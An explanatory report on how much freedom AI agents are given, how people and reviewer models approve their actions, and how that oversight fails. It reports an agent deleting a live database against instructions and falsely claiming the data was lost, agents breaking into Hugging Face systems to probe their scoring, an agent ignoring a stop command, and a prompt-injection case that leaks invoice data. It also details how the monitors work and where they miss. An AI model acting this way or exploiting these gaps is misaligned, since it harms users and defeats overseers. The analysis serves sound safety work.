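The remedy for an agent's mistakes depends on whether it fails consistently or at random. If it always fails on handwritten invoices, an office can give those to a clerk and check the others less. If it fails at random, running it twice helps. An agent that is right 95% of the time would be wrong twice on 0.25% of invoices, and the office could give a clerk the 9.5% on which only one run is right. A second run doesn't help with consistent mistakes, because the agent repeats them and the two answers agree.

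### Why an average doesn't identify the bad invoice

An office cannot tell from an agent's average success rate which invoices are wrong. A clerk's sense of which invoices are difficult may not help much either, since *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks people consider easy are often hard for agents. The office also cannot rely on the agent's own report, as the handbook tests by Panavas and colleagues showed.

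Checking a random sample of invoices takes less work than checking all of them and shows roughly how many are wrong, but it leaves the mistakes outside the sample uncorrected. If a clerk checks 100 invoices out of 1,000 and finds five errors, there are probably about 45 more in the other 900.

Whether the office needs someone to check the agent's work depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each invoice and catches every error. Each check then costs $2.50. If the average error costs $1,000, checking every invoice saves money if more than 1 in 400 is wrong (2.50 ÷ 1,000). The agent would therefore have to get at least 99.75% of invoices right to make the checker unnecessary. If each invoice takes 50 steps, that allows at most about one uncorrected mistake in 20,000 steps.

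An agent would also have to process about 1,200 test invoices in a row without an error before the office could be 95% confident that the agent's true error rate is below 1 in 400. The test invoices would have to resemble the ones that arrive later, and the office would have to run a new test for each new version of the model.

Company trials can be far smaller. In *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, Shlomov, Oved and colleagues describe a pilot of an IBM agent that answers recruiters' questions from company data. They report that it was nearly as accurate as agents built specially for the job, but they tested it on only 26 tasks. Even if an agent completed all 26 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 11%. IBM gave the agent read-only access, so a mistake could mislead a recruiter but couldn't alter a record.

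An agent can already be good enough to run unchecked where mistakes are cheap. If an agent sorts incoming invoices into folders, checking each one might take 30 seconds and cost 25 cents, while correcting a misfiled one might cost $5. Checking then saves money only if the agent misfiles more than 5% of invoices. An agent that files 97% correctly would be cheaper to run unchecked, although someone would still have to correct the other 3% as they were found.

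## How much freedom agents are given in practice

In 2025, most developers with an agent in live use let it take no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. An invoice agent could use all ten opening an email, reading the attachment, finding the contract and comparing the amounts, so a clerk would be involved in almost every invoice. Programmers let their agents run longer, and AI companies now give agents research tasks that last hours, but people still supervise much of that work.

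### What developers allow

The ten-step figure comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with an agent in production or in a pilot, and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Only 86 of the responses concerned an agent in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so the results for these agents rest on fewer than 86 answers.

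| Deployed agents in the survey | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can take at most four steps before they need user input | 47% | 60 |
| Can take at most ten steps | 68% | 60 |
| Have prompts that people write, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 |
| Have people check their output | 74% | 31 |
| Have a model grade their output | 52% | 31 |

Sixty-eight per cent of 60 is about 41 agents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 56% and 80%, and it wasn't random. Pan and colleagues recruited people through agent conferences, an online course, social media and their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They describe the result as a picture of the leading edge. The sampling could skew the figures either way. Developers who go to agent conferences may be more willing than most to give agents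 freedom, but a study of working systems also leaves out projects that failed because someone gave an agent too much of it.

The survey question was how many steps an agent "can" run before it needs input from its user, so the answers describe design limits. An agent with a limit of ten steps may need only three for most jobs. Steps also differ in size, since reading one email and searching a thousand contracts can each count as one. A few of the agents work for other programs, so the "user" may not be a person.

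In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, the developers had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent that handles insurance requests always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, though it has some choice in how it carries out each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sealed test environment.

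Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in computer services and proposes a repair. This saves an engineer the investigation, but she still has to decide whether to make the repair and carry it out.

People also mostly kept the job of specifying the work. They wrote 34% of the prompts entirely by hand and 45% with help from a model, while only 9% of agents had prompts from software that optimises them automatically. About half of the prompts were under 500 tokens, which is less than a page, but 12% were over 10,000. According to the interviews, the long ones had often grown as teams added exceptions and policy rules, much as an RPA script grows. Some maintenance also remained, because a new model can disrupt a workflow that developers have tuned to an old one. Some teams kept old models running for this reason.

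Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Developers in the survey ticked every evaluation method they used, so the result shows that human checks are common, but it doesn't show that people do most of the checking. Some interviewed teams had a model grade each output and sent the doubtful ones to an expert, along with a random sample of the rest.

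Developers valued their agents despite these tight limits. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, but interviewed teams estimated that the agents were still ten times faster than a person. A nurse preparing an insurance request may save a lot of time even if she reads and approves every result. But as The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* points out, the study has no concrete figures on productivity and relies on developers' perceptions of the benefits.

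The limits may have loosened since the interviews, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now more than a year old. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, they found more agents that could run for dozens of steps or without any limit. They think teams tighten the limits as a system approaches production. However, they did not follow individual systems over time, so the prototypes could also be an early sign of what companies will allow in production.

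### How programmers use a coding agent

Usage records show what people do with the freedom a product offers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models.

Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and this larger,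 more varied group may have changed the mix of turns. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

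The figures don't establish this, though it is plausible. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, but users who have turned approval off have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Not all interruptions are a form of control, either. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing information or a correction in 32% of cases and stopped Claude for being slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to go on alone.

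The API data cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic can see only individual tool calls, not the whole run each belongs to. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement, including the 73%, as upper bounds. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's staff checked them by hand. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The estimates also leave out any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see. The sample counts calls, so one long coding run with 500 edits counts as much as 500 agents that each make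 a single call.

People were less involved in harder tasks. A human appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A person can easily approve every step of a simple task, but a complex task may have thousands of steps.

Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Both examples fit the idea that people let agents work alone where mistakes do little harm. There were exceptions, such as agents trading cryptocurrency, which scored 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

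Anthropic studied its own product with its own model, and privacy rules kept its staff from reading most of the records. The company earns more when customers hand more work to agents, and it uses the findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Its report discloses many of these limitations, including that nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering.

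### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic draws the stronger conclusion from the same data that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. To support this, it compares METR's measured time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that these two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is how long the task would take a skilled person, whereas Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about five hours of human work, and the gap disappears. At twice the speed, it contains 84 minutes of human work, and the gap is still large. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much faster Claude works, so the comparison can't establish whether there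 is an overhang or how big it is.

The comparison also depends on the success rate required, since Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. A 42-minute turn exceeds that even if the model works no faster than a person, so the longest turns may already be longer than a careful user would allow. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report similarly found that, in everyday use, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

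A turn may be short because the task was small rather than because the user held the agent back. If someone asks for a one-line fix and gets it in 45 seconds, the agent had nothing more to do. A better measure of unused ability would be how often people stop or question an agent that would have succeeded if left alone, but Anthropic has no such figure.

It also found that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people gave existing models longer tasks as they learned to trust them. This is some evidence that the models could have handled more freedom than they were given, although changes in the product and its users could produce a similar curve. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.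 But the agent may have improved over those months, leaving people less to correct, so the fall doesn't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

Agents could probably have been given somewhat more freedom in coding, where a programmer can run tests to check their work. This argument is harder to apply to invoices. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine and finance, checking the output may take considerable effort, so people may be slower to trust agents there. To find out how much more freedom an agent could handle, a company could give it the same invoices under different approval settings and compare the errors and the staff time.

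### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reason to use their own agents to the limit of their abilities, and their staff know the agents well. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

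Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, so a person supervised even the work that Claude led, and directed the rest more closely. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, which makes the exact percentages hard to check.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. These figures exclude failed tasks. If the agents succeeded on, say, 60% of all tasks of that length, they would have completed fewer than 30% of the total without help.

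For a later study, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to late October 2026. It estimated that the company was advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. If that is right, a company can gain a great deal of speed from agents that don't work alone. Readers can't verify much of this, because Anthropic could redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

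Agents that need human input can also spend much of their time waiting for it. In October, Anthropic published a study of its own workplace, based on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were logging six hours for every hour their users worked. If those six hours include the same share of waiting, the agents worked for about 1.2 hours per human hour.

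Part of the waiting may come from employees running several agents and checking each in turn. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The agents also created work. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, compared with 10% the previous autumn.

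Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a system gains when only one part of it gets faster. If a programmer used to spend 60% of her time writing code and 40% reviewing it, an agent that wrote it instantly would make her at most 2.5 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.4). She would gain less if the agent's code took longer to review than her own.

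Anthropic runs so many agents that people can review only a tiny share of what the agents do. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It covered more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

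Approving those billion decisions at five seconds each would have taken about 5,600 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month. Anthropic's staff supervise the agents mostly at the level of whole tasks and rely on software to monitor individual actions.

### Offices outside software

There is much less evidence on ordinary office work. In Anthropic's API sample, no field other than software engineering made up more than a few per cent of tool calls. Pan and colleagues' survey is more useful here because, of the 69 agents whose developers named a field, 44% were used in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services (an agent could be in both). But the survey doesn't report step limits by field.

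Anthropic published *Working with AI* in November 2026, and HeadTopics summarises it in Japanese. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, over two months. Of 100 internal programs these customers had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. The customers more often valued AI for letting them handle more work or improve their service than for cutting costs. Only two of the 58 reported that employees had lost their jobs because of automation, although about two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI and ten had increased it for the same reason.

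This is consistent with agents taking over tasks while employees stay to do the rest, but the evidence is indirect. A company can keep all its staff because they still check the agent's work, or because the agent has freed them to handle more customers. The interviewees were also paying customers of the company that interviewed them, so the sample probably leaves out firms that tried agents and gave up.

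One law firm in the study added human work on purpose. Once AI began to write first drafts of some documents, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting, so the firm introduced a step in which a junior and a senior lawyer correct the AI's draft together. Because this step also trains the junior lawyer, a more accurate AI would not remove the need for it.

Business Today reports that Anthropic's own accounts-payable staff now process more invoices. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the invoice workflow, but it covers only output. The report doesn't include how many invoices went through without human intervention or how much time the staff spent on corrections.

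### Two costly failures

Few of the actions in the usage figures are irreversible, but a single mistake can be serious. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by giving instructions in plain language. By his account on social media, he had told the agent not to change anything without permission, and it deleted the application's live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

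The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from development ones. He said the company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Both measures limit the damage the agent can do, regardless of how well it follows instructions.

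The second failure was much larger. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably been responsible. A person can stop an agent only if they notice the problem in time, and by then the attack had been over for a week.

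The incident also delayed training at OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered the attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

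## Human approval of actions, and what can replace it

An approval gate lets a person stop a bad payment before it goes out, but only if they notice it is bad. People approve nearly everything that coding agents propose, and in experiments they let many harmful actions through. Because of this, some agents now send most approval decisions to a second model.

### From the proposal to the payment

Suppose an invoice agent tries to call the payment tool. Before running the call, the surrounding software looks up the rule for this kind of action, which may allow the call, forbid it or require a person's decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes such a program, which sits between an agent and its tools. If several rules apply to a call, the program follows the strictest.

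If a person has to decide, the software holds the call and displays a prompt. Most prompts show only the next action, which can hide a problem created by an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

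The workflow waits until the reviewer answers. Anthropic's study of its own workplace found that waiting for people can take up most of an agent's session. The facts can also change during the wait, for example if the supplier sends a corrected invoice an hour after the prompt appears.

Once the reviewer approves, the software runs the call. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying the approval to the exact details on the screen and checking again if any change, so that an agent can't get approval for a $700 payment and then make one for $7,000. If the reviewer refuses, the software can return the reason to the agent, which then looks for another way to finish and may reach the same result through a different action.

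### Other points at which people can decide

A company doesn't have to put a gate in front of every action.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | In the invoice workflow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every action | A clerk clicks "yes" for each entry and each payment | Slow, and it invites careless clicking |
| Approval of a plan | Once, before the work starts | A clerk approves "enter the invoices that match and list the rest" | The agent may depart from the plan |
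| Standing permissions | In advance, for each kind of action | Entering is allowed, paying needs approval, deleting is forbidden | Rules fit some later cases badly |
| Review afterwards | When the work is finished | A clerk compares the day's entries with the invoices | Too late for anything irreversible |
| A second model | Only if the model passes a case on | The model blocks a payment to an unfamiliar account | The model makes mistakes of its own |

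People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan is also easier to judge than one command in a long series. Even a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. In the auditor example, the plan would have looked harmless because the agent went wrong only when it read the vendor's note.

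Yan tested standing permissions on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let 8 necessary actions through and left the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. The last group set standing permissions at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

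The group that was asked about every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, the group with the model blocked 54%, and the group with standing rules blocked only 40%. Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were "ask", so the software sent most of the excessive actions back to the participants, who approved two-thirds of them. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

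Yan at first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited only for the group with rules, and the difference between that group and the one with the model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Going beyond the request isn't always harmful. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. A finance department may find it easier than a traveller does to write "never", because it knows from experience which payments it doesn't want.

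Programmers tend to err in the opposite direction, by letting agents act without approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

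Review afterwards works better if the agent's changes don't take effect immediately. Some systems let an agent work on a temporary copy of the files, and a person inspects all the changes together before they become permanent. An invoice office could have its agent save entries as drafts, which staff review once a day before the payment run. In code review, colleagues similarly look at a finished change before it joins the main program.

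### How much a reviewer can add

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step workflow without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If a reviewer checks every step and corrects 80% of the mistakes, mistakes remain in 0.4% of the steps.

| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Workflows finished without a mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 80% in the first 25 steps, 20% after that | 60% |

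A careful reviewer more than doubles the number of correct invoices, while a careless one barely increases it. If a careful reviewer's attention fades halfway through, the benefit falls by about half.

Approvals also take time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a plain prompt, so 50 prompts would take about 13 minutes. A clerk could probably have entered the invoice by hand in that time. People also refused 8% of the harmless requests shown with the plain prompt, which would mean about four needless interruptions in 50 steps.

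Reviewing the finished invoice once can work better than approving every step. If a clerk finds and fully corrects 80% of the faulty invoices, 87% of all invoices end up right (the 36% that were already right plus 80% of the remaining 64%). Approving every step gives a slightly lower share, because a faulty invoice often contains several mistakes and the clerk has to notice each one separately. A final review works only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible and the mistakes are still visible in the finished invoice.

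### How closely people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the widely repeated figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Neither publication specifies which sessions its figure covers. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

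Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

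The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it appeared at a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would tend to be the fastest clickers, so part of the drop would reflect who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts. Still, about six in seven testers missed a command that the company had chosen to be obvious.

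People did considerably better in the two academic experiments.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad actions among those shown | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 14% |

The comparison is rough because the tasks and the people differed. But reviewers did worst where bad actions were rare, as they are in real work. If one invoice payment in several hundred is wrong, a clerk approving them probably performs more like the reviewers in the last row than those in the first.

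Researchers studied similar problems long before agents existed. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, and it tends to decline when someone stops doing the work and only watches it. For example, a clerk who only approves the agent's match may never have opened the contract.

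*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar decline among people reviewing code written by agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers three explanations: the reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, they had too much to review, or they had stopped looking closely. It favours the last because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut back most on comments. But this would also happen if the agents had improved, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The data can't separate these explanations without a count of the mistakes the reviewers missed.

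### A second model as the approver

Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts is auto mode, a setting in which a model decides whether Claude Code may act. The company released it as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on several subscription plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Sessions that a program starts without a user present still begin with manual approval.

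Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Claude Code can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project, where a programmer can see and undo the changes. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system. The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with a bias towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

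The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and webpages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the file and webpage contents because they might contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents before they reach the agent. With this information removed, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

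When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Anthropic measured two kinds of mistake. A missed action is a dangerous one that the reviewer allows, and a wrongly blocked one is harmless.

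| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

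Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer blocks about eight of those along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to check every block would find that five in six were mistakes, and might soon start approving blocked actions without checking them. Sending blocks back to the agent avoids this, since the agent usually only has to try again after a wrong one.

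Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, far more than the testers refused. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A distracted person therefore adds almost nothing as a second reviewer, though a specialist reading a few selected cases might do much better.

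Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and unflagged sessions were excluded. In an outside test of planted instructions, 720 attempts against each of three Claude models all failed in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded with all approval switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

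Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes, and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, not whether it is correct. If an agent that is allowed to enter invoices types in the wrong amount, auto mode would probably let it pass. The company would need another check, such as code that compares the amount with the contract.

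A reviewing model can also misjudge a command because its input is the command's text, not its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another whose clean-up instructions are written differently. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command inside a sealed container, records what it does and gives a reviewing model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

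Caper let harm through in 6.7% of tasks on one benchmark, while six other systems did so in 14.8% to 21.2%. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built around commands with hidden effects, Caper's rate was 7.8% and the others' rates ranged from 35% to 94%. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The researchers tested Auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's own, so its score doesn't measure the product customers use. Each system attempted each task only once.

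An invoice office could use the same method for data entry by letting the agent work in a copy of the accounts and then inspecting the result. The method wouldn't work for payments, because the office can't send a payment as a test and then restore the bank to its earlier state.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to supervise them

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the current state of the work. Yet people expect them to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

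*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. Supervising an agent takes concentration and good knowledge of the work. People maintain both through practice, and they get less practice when they use agents. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the longer people supervise agents, the worse they become at it. They also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on approvals from users who are too tired to look closely, the agents learn to produce work that looks right at a glance.

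Mitchell and colleagues support the parts of this argument with decades of research on automation and newer studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They also cite developers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review.

The conclusion is an inference. The position paper has no experiment of its own, and it describes no measurement of how many of an agent's errors the same reviewers catch before and after months of use. The brain study is weak evidence about clerks, because writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from approving payments. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

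Fatigue is also different from loss of skill. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session can't have forgotten how to program in an afternoon, and a break might have restored their attention. Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and a break wouldn't fix it. The company whose bot entered wrong exchange rates is a better example of lost skill. Its staff needed a week to find the fault because they had lost track of how the step worked. This is only one anecdote, but the cause is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

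One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help but warn that explanations can also increase unwarranted trust in the agent. Neither side has the long-term data to settle the matter.

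### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic gives a more optimistic account, in which experienced users still supervise the agent by interrupting it. This protects the work only if the user is watching, notices the mistake and reacts before it does damage.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's code. The researchers gave 36 participants a series of programming tasks and a coding agent, and tracked their eye movements, actions and results. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a fault that made the automatic checks fail or a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, while remaining confident in their work. Some of those who missed them had run general checks that could not have revealed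 the fault, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, the same researchers found that people often didn't watch the agent at all. One scrolled through YouTube while it worked. Another said they didn't look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

Even an attentive user may be too late to stop an agent. An invoice agent, for example, can send a payment in less time than it takes to read the supplier's name. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

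The optimistic account is probably right about mistakes that people can see and undo, such as when an agent gets stuck or starts on the wrong task. Programmers deal with many such mistakes, which may be why interrupting the agent suits them. A wrong amount in an invoice gives no obvious sign that something is wrong, so watching the agent type it is a poor way to find the error.

### Review when output doubles

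When agents produce more work, somebody has to review more of it or review it less thoroughly. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

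| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level because there were also more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

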